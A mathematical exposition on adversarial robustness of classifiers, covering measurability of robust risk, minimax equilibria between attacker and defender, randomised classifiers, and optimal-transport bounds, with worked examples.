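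In three dimensions, the expansion of a Borel set can fail to be Borel, and Pydi and Jog give a construction. Start with a Borel set $S$ in the square $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ whose projection onto the first axis is not Borel. Such sets exist. Bend the square into a half-cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ by moving each point $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1,\,x_2,\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-x_2^2})$, and let $A$ be the bent copy of $S$, which is still Borel. Every point of the half-cylinder is exactly $\varepsilon$ from the point on the cylinder's axis with the same first coordinate, and further than $\varepsilon$ from the rest of the axis. So the attacker can reach $A$ from $(t,0,0)$ exactly when $S$ has a point with first coordinate $t$. The points of the axis that lie in the expansion of $A$ therefore form a copy of the projection of $S$. If the expansion were Borel, the projection would be too, which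 contradicts the choice of $S$.

The problem arises only in the formula with the supremum inside the expectation. The other three attackers move the data first and evaluate the loss afterwards, so with a Borel loss their averages always exist. The problem also matters more in theory than in experiments. On a data set of $N$ examples, the robust risk is an average of $N$ numbers, so measurability is not an issue. Pydi and Jog grant that applied researchers may be able to ignore the problem safely, but say it has led to incorrect proofs and missing assumptions in theoretical papers.

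### Why closing the expansion breaks the budget

One quick repair is to use the closed expansion $A^\varepsilon$, which contains every input whose distance from $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$. This set is always closed, hence Borel, so the formula always has a value. But the value may be wrong. The distance from a set is an infimum, so $A^\varepsilon$ may contain inputs that are farther than $\varepsilon$ from every point of $A$.

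Suppose a classifier outputs "plus" on the open interval $A=(0,1)$ and "minus" elsewhere, and the attacker's budget is 0.25. Half the data is a minus at −0.25, and the other half is a plus at 0.5. The attacker would have to move the minus example past 0 to cause a mistake, which takes more than 0.25, and the plus example is 0.5 from the nearest input classified as "minus". The robust error is therefore 0. The Minkowski expansion of $A$, $(-0.25,\,1.25)$, excludes the minus example, but the closed expansion, $[-0.25,\,1.25]$, includes it. The closed formula therefore gives a robust error of 1/2, as if the attacker could exceed the budget by an arbitrarily small amount.

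### Giving the expansion a probability

A better repair leaves the expansion alone and extends $P$ to more sets. If $A$ is Borel, the pairs $(x,x')$ with $x'$ in $A$ and $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ form a Borel set, and the expansion of $A$ is the projection of that set onto $x$. The expansion is therefore an analytic set, meaning a continuous image of a Borel set. An analytic set need not be Borel, but for any given distribution, it contains one Borel set and is contained in another of equal probability, so we can give it that same probability.

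The completion of $P$ extends $P$ to all sets that fit between two Borel sets in this way, and leaves the probabilities of Borel sets unchanged. A set is universally measurable if it belongs to the completion of every finite Borel measure. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) defines the universal σ-algebra as the intersection of all these completions. By convention, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses the completed measure for any integral over an expansion.

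With this convention, Pydi and Jog prove in Theorem 1 that the robust error is well defined for every Borel region. They prove in Theorem 3 that it equals both the map risk and the distributional risk. The kernel risk lies between those two, so it equals them as well. The proof uses a selection theorem, which gives, for any $\delta>0$, a measurable map that stays within the budget and brings the loss at every input to within $\delta$ of the worst. Since the loss is either 0 or 1, a map with $\delta=1/2$ attains the worst loss everywhere.

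In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog allow all Lebesgue-measurable regions, roughly those with a well-defined volume, and not only Borel ones. The Minkowski expansion lies between the open expansion, which contains the inputs at distance less than $\varepsilon$ from $A$, and the closed one. These two differ by the set $E$ of inputs at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $A$. Pydi and Jog show that $E$ is porous, meaning that every small ball contains another ball, smaller by a fixed factor, that misses $E$.

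To see why, let $e$ be a point in $E$ and $r$ a small radius. Some point $a$ of $A$ is less than $\varepsilon+r/4$ from $e$. Every point within $r/4$ of the point that lies $r/2$ from $e$ towards $a$ is less than $\varepsilon$ from $a$, so it is not in $E$. A similar argument covers balls centred outside $E$. Porous sets have zero volume, so the Minkowski expansion differs from an open set by a set of zero volume and is therefore Lebesgue measurable.

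If the data have densities, a set of zero volume also has zero probability. The robust error is then well defined and equals the closed formula. Pydi and Jog state that the robust error is also well defined for data without densities, but this can fail. Suppose the minus examples are spread evenly along the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ in the plane. Let $V$ be a subset of $[0,1]$ that has no well-defined length, and let $A$ be the set of points $(v,\varepsilon)$ with $v$ in $V$. Since $A$ lies on a line, it has zero area and is Lebesgue measurable. But the attacker can reach $A$ from $(t,0)$ exactly when $t$ is in $V$, so the error on the minus class would be the length of $V$.

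For Lebesgue-measurable regions, Theorem 5 of Pydi and Jog says that the pointwise and distributional risks agree. They prove it with the theory of capacities, which they also use to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof produces a worst distribution but no map that leads to it. With densities, a map is easy to construct. List a sequence of points that is dense in $A$, and send each minus example to the first of them that is less than $\varepsilon$ away, if there is one. This moves everything in the open expansion into $A$, and the rest of the Minkowski expansion has probability zero. Plus examples can be sent into $A^c$ in the same way. (The distributional risk here has to leave out any $Q$ that gives $A$ no probability.)

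### Losses other than a count of mistakes

For a general loss, we can look at one level at a time. The worst loss at an input exceeds a number $t$ exactly when some input within $\varepsilon$ has a loss above $t$, so

$$\{x:\,g_\varepsilon(x,y)>t\}=\{x:\,g(x,y)>t\}^{\oplus\varepsilon}$$

A loss is upper semi-analytic if the set where it exceeds $t$ is analytic for every $t$, as is true of every Borel loss. The expansion of an analytic set is analytic, so the worst-case loss is universally measurable and the robust risk is well defined. The same formula holds for losses that are only Lebesgue measurable if the data have densities.

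Theorem 4 of Pydi and Jog states that the pointwise risk equals the distributional risk if the loss is upper semi-analytic, and that all four risks are equal if it is also upper semi-continuous. But their proof constructs a measurable map within $\delta$ of the worst loss for every upper semi-analytic loss. Letting $\delta$ shrink to zero shows that the map risk and the kernel risk also equal the pointwise risk. So the four risks are equal even without upper semi-continuity, which is only needed to ensure that some map attains the supremum. For example, no map attains it for the earlier loss that rises towards 1 and then drops to 0.

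| Loss | Data | Equal risks | Does a worst attack exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, Borel region | any | all four | yes, as a map |
| 0-1 loss, Lebesgue-measurable region in Euclidean space | with densities | all four, and the closed formula | yes, as a map |
| Upper semi-analytic, which includes every Borel loss | any | all four | not always |
| Upper semi-continuous | any | all four | yes, as a map, if closed balls are compact |

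The compactness condition in the last row is missing from the statement by Pydi and Jog, though their proof uses it.

Later papers often assume such conditions. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), which studies how many examples robust learning needs, assumes that the extreme values over each input's set of possible attacks are measurable. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) discusses the link between the distributional and pointwise formulas only informally and assumes that its optimal classifier is measurable. Both assumptions are reasonable because the counterexamples are so contrived.

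### What a neural network satisfies

An ordinary network with continuous activation functions computes scores that vary continuously with the input. If the loss is a continuous function of those scores, as cross-entropy is, then the loss is also continuous in the input and therefore upper semi-continuous, so all four attackers agree and a worst map exists. The universal completion is also unnecessary, because the supremum of a continuous loss over a ball equals its supremum over the countably many moves with rational coordinates, and a countable supremum of Borel functions is Borel. Meunier and colleagues also require a bounded loss. Cross-entropy is unbounded in general, but a continuous loss is bounded on images because pixel values stay within a fixed range.

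*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who is penalized for distance instead of facing a hard limit also has a measurable worst-case map. This holds if the loss is differentiable and Lipschitz in the input, meaning that its slope is bounded.

The 0-1 loss is upper semi-continuous under the tie rule of Meunier and colleagues, which counts a score of zero as a mistake for both labels. Frank and Niles-Weed classify a score of zero as "minus", so the loss is not upper semi-continuous for minus examples. Theorem 3 still applies because the region where the network predicts "plus" is open and therefore Borel. So the four attackers agree under this rule too, and a worst map exists.

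With several classes and any fixed rule for ties, the region where the network is wrong about a given class is a finite combination of open and closed sets. In Euclidean space, every such region is a countable union of compact sets. The expansion of each compact set is closed, and the expansion of the whole region is the countable union of these closed sets, so it is Borel. A network with continuous scores therefore can't produce anything like the half-cylinder example.

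Some networks round each pixel to one of a few levels before they process the image, which makes even the cross-entropy loss discontinuous. The loss is still Borel, so the four risks agree. A worst map also exists, because there are finitely many rounded images and so the loss takes only finitely many values. If $\delta$ is smaller than the smallest gap between those values, any map within $\delta$ of the worst loss attains it.

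## Three points on a line: an equilibrium that needs a randomised classifier

Now that the attacker can commit to a distribution, we can compare the two orders of play. Meunier and colleagues begin with a game small enough to solve by hand. Half of the data is a minus at 0, and the other half is plus, divided equally between −1 and 1. The attacker's budget is 1. The defender has only two classifiers to choose from, with the scores

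$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12,\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12$$

A positive score means "plus", a negative score means "minus", and a score of zero counts as a mistake for either label. So $f_1$, the left classifier, predicts "plus" to the left of −0.5, and $f_2$, the right classifier, predicts "plus" to the right of 0.5. Both are correct at 0, but the left classifier misclassifies the plus at 1 and the right classifier misclassifies the plus at −1, so each has an ordinary error of 1/4.

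| Example | Probability | Where the attacker can move it | Left classifier | Right classifier | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minus at 0 | 1/2 | −1 to 1 | wrong at −1 | wrong at 1 | wrong half the time at either end |
| plus at −1 | 1/4 | −2 to 0 | wrong at 0 | wrong already | always wrong at 0 |
| plus at 1 | 1/4 | 0 to 2 | wrong already | wrong at 0 | always wrong at 0 |
| **Robust error** | | | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

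Either classifier alone has a robust error of 1, the worst possible. Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin, after the attacker has moved the input, to decide which classifier answers. This does nothing for the plus points, because both classifiers answer "minus" at 0 and the attacker can bring both points there. But no location between −1 and 1 fools both classifiers about the minus. The attacker has to pick a side, and the attack works half the time. The robust error of the mixture is therefore

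$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 1=\tfrac34$$

The ordinary error stays at 1/4. If the left classifier answers with probability $p$, the attacker moves the minus to the side that fools whichever classifier is more likely to answer. The robust error is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max(p,1-p)$, which is lowest for a fair coin, $p=\tfrac12$.

### The attacker's side

Against the even mixture, the attacker can move the minus to −1 or to 1 with the same result. But an attacker who has to commit first must split it, as in the earlier example of a class at 0. If the minus always went to 1, the defender would use the left classifier and the error would fall to 1/2. The best commitment splits the minus evenly between the two ends and moves both plus points to 0:

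$$Q^*=\tfrac14\,\delta_{(-1,\,\text{minus})}+\tfrac14\,\delta_{(1,\,\text{minus})}+\tfrac12\,\delta_{(0,\,\text{plus})}$$

Here $\delta$ stands for a distribution that puts all its mass on one labelled point. Every move has length 1, so $Q^*$ is reachable.

On $Q^*$, the left classifier misclassifies the minus at −1 and the plus at 0, so its error is 3/4. The right classifier has the same error by symmetry, and so does every mixture of the two. The defender therefore gains nothing by changing the odds or using only one of them. The attacker can't gain either, because the even mixture misclassifies the minus at most half the time wherever the attacker moves it, and already misclassifies the plus points every time. The even mixture and $Q^*$ therefore form a mixed Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 3/4.

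Both players need to randomise for the two orders of play to agree:

| Who may randomise | Error if the defender commits first | Error if the attacker commits first | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| only the attacker | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| only the defender | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| both | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Randomising matters only for the player who commits first. An attacker replying to a fixed classifier doesn't need to randomise, as we have already seen, and neither does a defender replying to a fixed attack. Meunier and colleagues use this to show that an attacker who goes first gets the same value whether or not the defender may randomise. In this game, if neither player may randomise and each keeps replying to the other, their choices repeat in a cycle.

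### What the coin is worth

The coin only helps if the attacker can't see how it lands. An attacker who knew which classifier was about to answer would fool it every time, and the robust error would be back at 1. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into an exact formula. For each example, add up the probabilities of all the classifiers in the mixture that the attacker could fool one at a time, and subtract the largest total probability that the attacker can fool with a single move. They call the difference the matching penny gap, and they prove that

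$$R_\varepsilon(\text{mixture})=\text{average robust error of its members}-\text{average matching penny gap}$$

In the three-point game, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for the minus point. It is 0 for the plus points, because moving a plus point to 0 makes both classifiers misclassify it. The average gap is 1/4, and 1 − 1/4 gives the 3/4 found earlier.

The formula also shows that a mixture beats the best single classifier in the family exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average robust error and the lowest robust error in the family. Mixing a good classifier with a much worse one can therefore be worse than using the good one alone, even if no single move fools both.

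Randomising helps the defender less the more often the attacker can retry. Robust error assumes a single attempt, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention other work in which the attacker makes several independent attempts and needs the classifier to err only once. Against the even mixture, each attempt on the minus succeeds with probability 1/2. With three attempts and a new coin toss each time, at least one succeeds with probability 7/8, which raises the overall error from 3/4 to 15/16.

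### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Meunier and colleagues extends the result to almost any family of classifiers. Let $\Theta$ be the set of parameters that the defender may choose from, such as all possible weights of a network, and let $\ell(\theta,(x,y))$ be the loss of classifier $\theta$ at a labelled input. A mixture is now a probability distribution $\mu$ over $\Theta$. If the loss always lies between 0 and some bound $M$, and is upper semi-continuous in the input for every $\theta$, then

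$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\,\inf_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]$$

So the duality gap is zero, and the attacker has an optimal distribution. The family can be finite or infinite, convex or not. The result also requires that the loss be measurable, that closed balls of inputs be compact, and that $\Theta$ be a complete, separable metric space, as the set of all weight vectors is. Neural networks with continuous activation functions qualify, even under the 0-1 loss, because a score of zero counts as a mistake.

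The proof needs four facts about the payoff and the players' choices. One is that the payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed. We have already seen this for $Q$. It holds for $\mu$ because if the defender tosses a coin to choose between two mixtures, the expected loss is the weighted average of the two mixtures' expected losses. Another is that the set of mixtures is convex, even if the family of classifiers is not. There may be no classifier halfway between two others, but the defender can always toss a coin to choose between them.

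On the attacker's side, we already know that $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is convex and weakly compact.

The last fact is that the expected loss is upper semi-continuous in $Q$, which we have used before without a proof. To prove it, fix a mixture and let $v(x,y)$ be $M$ minus its average loss at $(x,y)$. This function is nonnegative and, by Fatou's lemma, lower semi-continuous, so it is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions $v_n$. If $Q_k$ converges weakly to $Q$, then for every $n$

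$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[v_n]=\lim_{k}\mathbb{E}_{Q_k}[v_n]\;\le\;\liminf_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_k}[v]$$

As $n$ grows, the left side rises to $\mathbb{E}_Q[v]$. The average of $v$ at the limit is therefore no higher than the averages leading up to it, and the expected loss is no lower.

Here Meunier and colleagues cite a minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which requires convexity on both sides but compactness on only one. A short direct argument also works for this game. Let $D$ be the loss the attacker can guarantee by committing first, and let $c$ be any number above $D$.

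1. For every reachable $Q$, some classifier has an expected loss below $c$. Otherwise the attacker could secure $c$ by committing to $Q$.
2. For each classifier, the distributions on which its expected loss is below $c$ form an open set, by upper semi-continuity. These open sets cover $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$, and since $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is compact, finitely many of them are enough. Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ be the corresponding classifiers.
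3. Plot each reachable $Q$ as a point in $L$-dimensional space whose coordinates are the expected losses of these classifiers on $Q$. The points form a convex set, because the payoff is linear and $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is convex. None of them has all its coordinates at $c$ or above.
4. The region where all coordinates are at least $c$ is convex too, so a hyperplane separates it from the attacker's set. The hyperplane's coefficients are nonnegative, because the region extends upwards without limit, and we can scale them to add up to 1. If the defender uses them as odds for $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$, the expected loss is at most $c$ on every reachable distribution.

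Since $c$ can be arbitrarily close to $D$, the defender can get arbitrarily close to $D$ even when committing first. Going first is never an advantage, so the defender can't get below $D$, and the two sides of the theorem are equal. The argument also shows that a mixture of finitely many classifiers can get within any given distance of the optimum, though it doesn't give the number needed.

We can plot the three-point game with the left classifier's error on the horizontal axis and the right classifier's error on the vertical axis. The attacker's best options lie on the line segment from (1, 1/2) to (1/2, 1). The attacker can reach either end without splitting the minus, but must split it to reach the midpoint, (3/4, 3/4). The line through the segment gives the two errors equal weight, so the defender does best by choosing each classifier with probability 1/2.

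The proof uses only two properties of the attacker's set, convexity and compactness. Meunier and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore also holds for other compact sets defined by transport costs.

### Exact and approximate equilibria

The theorem guarantees an optimal choice for the attacker but not for the defender. Meunier and colleagues therefore define a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium as a pair $(\mu_\delta,Q^*)$ in which $Q^*$ is optimal for an attacker who commits first, and the robust risk of $\mu_\delta$ is at most $\delta$ above the value of the game. The expected loss of the pair then lies between the value and the value plus $\delta$. By deviating, the attacker can't raise the loss above the upper bound and the defender can't lower it below the lower bound, so neither gains more than $\delta$. By Corollary 1, such a pair exists for every $\delta>0$, and an exact equilibrium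 exists whenever the defender has an optimal mixture.

With finitely many classifiers, the defender always has a best choice of odds for picking among them, because the robust risk is a continuous function of the odds and the possible odds form a closed and bounded set. This covers the three-point game. With infinitely many classifiers, a best choice still exists if $\Theta$ is compact and the loss is lower semi-continuous in $\theta$, meaning that the loss never jumps up in the limit as the parameters converge.

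The 0-1 loss often fails that last condition. As the parameters change, the score of a correctly classified example may shrink towards zero. The loss is then 0 until the limit, where it jumps to 1.

For example, suppose half the data is labelled plus and sits at 1, the other half is labelled minus and is spread evenly from −2 to −1, and the attacker's budget is 1. The defender chooses a threshold $t$ between −1 and 0 and answers "plus" to the right of it. If $t$ is slightly below 0, the plus is safe, because the attacker can bring it only as far as 0. The attacker can move a minus to $t$ or beyond only if it starts within $|t|$ of −1, so the robust error is $|t|/2$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ approaches 0. But at $t=0$ the attacker can put the plus exactly on the threshold, and the error jumps to 1/2. Mixing thresholds doesn't help, because any mixture gives some probability either to 0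 or to thresholds below some fixed negative number, and either makes the robust error positive. The value of the game is therefore 0, but the defender can only approach it.

Continuous losses can cause the same problem if the weights are unbounded. One example is the loss 1 − p, where p is the probability that a network gives to the true label. On well-separated data, the defender can keep lowering this loss by scaling up the weights but can never bring it to zero.

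Descriptions of the theorem sometimes omit a condition needed for an exact equilibrium. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat the game on a finite data set as a search for an exact equilibrium, with one attack distribution for the ball around each example. They credit Meunier and colleagues with proving that an equilibrium exists "under mild assumptions". Bounded and upper semi-continuous losses guarantee only approximate equilibria, so the assumptions must also ensure that the defender has an optimal mixture.

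### Convex losses, where averaging replaces mixing

In Theorem 3, Meunier and colleagues also assume that $\Theta$ is convex and that the loss is a convex function of $\theta$ at every labelled input. The duality gap is then zero for deterministic classifiers, so the defender does not need to randomise.

To see why, take any finite mixture $\mu$ and let $\bar\theta$ be the average of its parameters, weighted by the odds. Since $\Theta$ is convex, $\bar\theta$ is in the family, and by Jensen's inequality

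$$\ell(\bar\theta,(x,y))\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]$$

This is true at every input, so the single classifier $\bar\theta$ does at least as well as the mixture against every attack.

The left and right classifiers average to $\tfrac12(f_1+f_2)=-\tfrac12$, a constant score that always gives the label "minus". The hinge loss is $\max(0,1-f(x))$ for a plus and $\max(0,1+f(x))$ for a minus. Under this loss, the robust risk is 2 for either classifier alone, 5/4 for their even mixture, and 1 for the constant score.

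The 0-1 loss isn't convex, so averaging classifiers' parameters can increase it. Suppose an even mixture contains one classifier that gives a plus a score of 1 and another that gives it −3. The mixture misclassifies the plus half the time, but the averaged score is −1, which misclassifies it every time.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in the plane. One class has a single point with probability 1/2, and the other has three points with probability 1/6 each. The defender may use any linear classifier, so the parameter set is convex. Every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/3, but choosing between a suitable pair of them with equal probability lowers it to 1/4.

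The convex result is of limited use for classification. It covers linear models trained with a hinge or logistic loss, but cross-entropy is not convex in the weights of a neural network. Meunier and colleagues add that, according to earlier work, no convex loss is a good surrogate for the 0-1 loss under attack. So a defender might find the equilibrium of a convex game and still have a classifier that makes more mistakes than necessary.

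### Adding one classifier to the family

The value of 3/4 depends on the two classifiers the defender started with. Suppose we add a classifier that always predicts "minus". It classifies the minus point correctly and misclassifies both plus points wherever the attacker moves them, so its robust error is 1/2.

The attacker can guarantee an error of 1/2 against any classifier by leaving the minus at 0 and moving both plus points there. All the data is then at 0, where any answer is wrong half the time. The constant classifier and this attack form a pure equilibrium with value 1/2. If the defender gives the left and right classifiers probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the robust error is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max(p_1,p_2)$, so using either of them increases it. The best defence in this game is to ignore the input, which raises the ordinary error from 1/4 to 1/2.

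The defender doesn't need a constant classifier for this. A linear classifier that answers "plus" to the right of 10 gives the same answers as the constant everywhere the attacker can reach. So if all linear classifiers on the line are available, the defender doesn't need randomness on this data set, and no mixture can beat the constant. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better, but their game restricts the attacker differently.

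Adding classifiers to the family may also make $Q^*$ a worse choice for an attacker who goes first. Against the three classifiers, $Q^*$ still guarantees an error of 1/2, because the constant classifier is wrong about the plus points at 0. But a classifier that answers "plus" only between −0.5 and 0.5 makes no mistakes on $Q^*$. If the defender can also use that classifier, an attacker who goes first should move every point to 0 instead.

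Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a general condition under which mixing is useless with two classes. It applies when the regions in which the classifiers answer "plus" are closed under union and intersection, meaning that the family also contains the classifiers that answer "plus" on the union or the intersection of any two of these regions. To see why this works, let $p(x)$ be the probability that a mixture answers "plus" at $x$. For each level $t$ between 0 and 1, let $A_t$ be the region where $p(x)>t$. The robust error of the mixture is then the average of the robust errors of these regions:

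$$R_\varepsilon(\text{mixture})=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(A_t)\,dt$$

An average can't be lower than all of its terms, so at least one region gives a deterministic classifier that does as well as the mixture. For a finite mixture, every $A_t$ is a union of intersections of the members' "plus" regions, so a family closed under both operations contains that classifier.

For the even mixture of the left and right classifiers, levels below 1/2 give the union of the two regions. Answering "plus" on the union has a robust error of 1, because the attacker can move the minus to either end and both plus points to 0. Levels from 1/2 upwards give the intersection, which is empty, so the classifier always answers "minus" and has a robust error of 1/2. The average of the two errors is 3/4. The original family needed randomisation because it did not include the classifier that always answers "minus".

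This argument works only for two classes. With three or more, *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data on which randomising significantly lowers the best possible robust error.

For two classes, a defender whose mixture beats all its members can therefore get the same benefit from a deterministic classifier in a larger family. A network that computes the minimum of two classifiers' scores outputs "plus" on the intersection of their "plus" regions, and one that computes the maximum outputs "plus" on the union. Networks of one fixed architecture usually don't include all such combinations, so a mixture of them may still do better than any single one.

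## Two overlapping classes and an unrestricted classifier: a pure equilibrium

The defender in the three-point game had to randomize only because the family of classifiers was so small. Suppose the defender can now answer "plus" on any measurable region. With two classes and a loss that counts mistakes, the game then has a pure equilibrium, and we can compute its value from the data alone.

Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed on a line with variance 1, the minus class with mean −1 and the plus class with mean 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier is a threshold at 0. It misclassifies minus examples more than one standard deviation above their mean and plus examples more than one standard deviation below theirs, so the Bayes error is $\Pr(Z>1)=0.159$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

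An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can push a minus example over the threshold if it starts to the right of −0.5, which is half a standard deviation above the minus class's mean. The plus class is symmetric, so the robust error of the threshold is $\Pr(Z>0.5)=0.309$.

No classifier does better. Suppose the attacker commits to shifting every minus example 0.5 to the right and every plus example 0.5 to the left. The attacked classes are then normal with means −0.5 and 0.5, and the lowest error any classifier can reach on them is 0.309, again with the threshold at 0. The threshold and the double shift are therefore a pure equilibrium with value 0.309.

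The same argument works for any budget up to 1 and gives a value of $\Pr(Z>1-\varepsilon)$. At a budget of 1, the attacker can make the two classes identical, and no classifier beats guessing. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* solves the general case of two equally common normal classes with equal variances. The threshold midway between the means is optimal if the budget is at most half the distance between them. For larger budgets, the best classifier assigns every point to the same class. The midpoint is also the best threshold without an attacker, so in this case robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy until the budget exceeds half the distance between the means.

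### A best response that is not an equilibrium

The double shift moves a minus example at −5 to −4.5, which causes no mistake. An attacker who only wants to beat the threshold at 0 can leave such examples alone. It is enough to move minus examples between −0.5 and 0 to the right by 0.5, and plus examples between 0 and 0.5 to the left by 0.5. This attack also gives the threshold an error of 0.309, so it is a best response.

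It fails as a commitment, though. After the attack, all the data between −0.5 and 0 are plus and all the data between 0 and 0.5 are minus. A defender who knows this can swap the two labels between −0.5 and 0.5 and keep the original labels elsewhere. The only remaining mistakes are on minus examples that began above 0.5 and plus examples that began below −0.5, so the error falls to $\Pr(Z>1.5)=0.067$.

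| Attack | Error of the threshold at 0 | Lowest error of any classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| move only the examples near 0 | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| shift both classes by 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 |

The swapped classifier is not an equilibrium choice either. It outputs "plus" from −0.5 to 0 and beyond 0.5, so the attacker can fool it on every minus example to the right of −1, which is half of them. Its robust error is 0.5, no better than a constant classifier's.

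*A Notion of Uniqueness* gives two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium. The attack must make the classifier err as often as the budget allows, and the classifier must choose the more common label at almost every location in the attacked data. The attack near the threshold meets the first condition but fails the second. Moving the distant examples matters because it ensures that the threshold at 0 remains the best classifier against the attack.

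### Examples that can meet halfway

If a minus point and a plus point are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where any label the classifier assigns is wrong for one of them. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) call such a pair adversarially indistinguishable and use families of these pairs to derive lower bounds on the error.

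Let $p_-$ and $p_+$ be the distributions of the two classes, each scaled to total mass 1, and suppose for now that the classes are equally common. A coupling of $p_-$ and $p_+$ pairs off all the minus examples with all the plus examples. (The couplings used so far paired an example with its own attacked version.) The best pairing for the attacker leaves as few pairs as possible more than $2\varepsilon$ apart:

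$$D_\varepsilon(p_-,p_+)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(p_-,p_+)}\pi\big(d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\big)$$

$D_\varepsilon$ is the optimal transport cost when moves of distance up to $2\varepsilon$ count as 0 and longer moves count as 1. In a share $1-D_\varepsilon$ of the pairs, an adversary can move both points to the same place, where any classifier misclassifies at least one of them. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

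Pydi and Jog prove that this bound is exact and connect it to the game. Let $q_-$ and $q_+$ range over the attacked versions of the two classes, meaning all distributions within infinity-Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of $p_-$ and $p_+$. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(q_-,q_+)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. Then

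$$\begin{aligned}
\inf_A R_\varepsilon(A)&=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_-,p_+)\big]\\
&=\tfrac12\Big[1-\min_{q_-,\,q_+}\mathrm{TV}(q_-,q_+)\Big]\\
&=\max_{q_-,\,q_+}\;\inf_A\;\tfrac12\big[q_-(A)+q_+(A^c)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The left side of the first line is the lowest robust error when the defender commits first. The last line is the highest Bayes error over all pairs of reachable distributions, which is the outcome when the attacker commits first. The duality gap is therefore zero, and the attacker's best commitment is the pair closest in total variation. Bhagoji and colleagues had already proved a version of the first equality, and Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

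For the two normal classes, we can pair a minus at $x$ with a plus at $x+1$, which is $2\varepsilon$ away. Shifting each point by $\varepsilon$ toward the other puts both at $x+0.5$. The shifted densities overlap in an area of 0.617, so we can pair that share of the mass, and $D_\varepsilon=0.383$. Half of 0.617 is 0.309, the value found before.

We can prove that the transport cost $D_\varepsilon$ equals the total variation distance between the closest pair of attacked classes by bounding each by the other. First, starting from a best pairing, we move both members of every pair within $2\varepsilon$ of each other to their midpoint and leave the other pairs in place. No example moves more than $\varepsilon$, and the two attacked classes now coincide except on a share $D_\varepsilon$ of their mass, so their total variation distance is at most $D_\varepsilon$. Conversely, for any reachable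 $q_-$ and $q_+$, some coupling matches a share $1-\mathrm{TV}(q_-,q_+)$ of the mass at identical locations. The members of each matched pair moved at most $\varepsilon$ each, so they started at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and $D_\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $\mathrm{TV}(q_-,q_+)$.

For the normal classes, the midpoint construction gives an equilibrium attack different from the double shift. It moves every minus example that lies to the right of −0.5, but only some of those further left. At −1, for instance, it moves 61% of the minus examples, although the move doesn't take any of them across the threshold.

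The proof needs a midpoint for every pair. Pydi and Jog say that a space has the midpoint property if any two points have a third exactly halfway between them, as in every normed vector space. They introduce the property for the equality with total variation and state the transport formula without it, but the formula needs it too. Suppose the input space has only two locations, a distance 1 apart, with a minus at one and a plus at the other, and the budget is 0.6. The examples are closer than $2\varepsilon$, so the formula gives a value of 1/2. But the attacker can't move either example, because no other location is within 0.6 of it, so the true value is 0. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning 1 to a pair of examples when no location is within reach of both, whatever the distance between them.

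### From a pairing to a classifier

A pairing shows that the error can't be lower than some number. To show that a classifier reaches this number, we need the other side of the transport problem, which Strassen's theorem supplies. The theorem came up earlier as a test of whether an attacked distribution is reachable. Applied to the two classes with a distance of $2\varepsilon$, it becomes

$$\sup_S\big[p_-(S)-p_+(S^{2\varepsilon})\big]=D_\varepsilon(p_-,p_+)$$

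where $S^{2\varepsilon}$ contains every input at distance at most $2\varepsilon$ from $S$. If a set $S$ of inputs holds 60% of the minus class and only 25% of the plus class lies within $2\varepsilon$ of it, at least 35% of the minus examples have no partner in range. The theorem adds that some choice of $S$ explains essentially all the pairs that fail.

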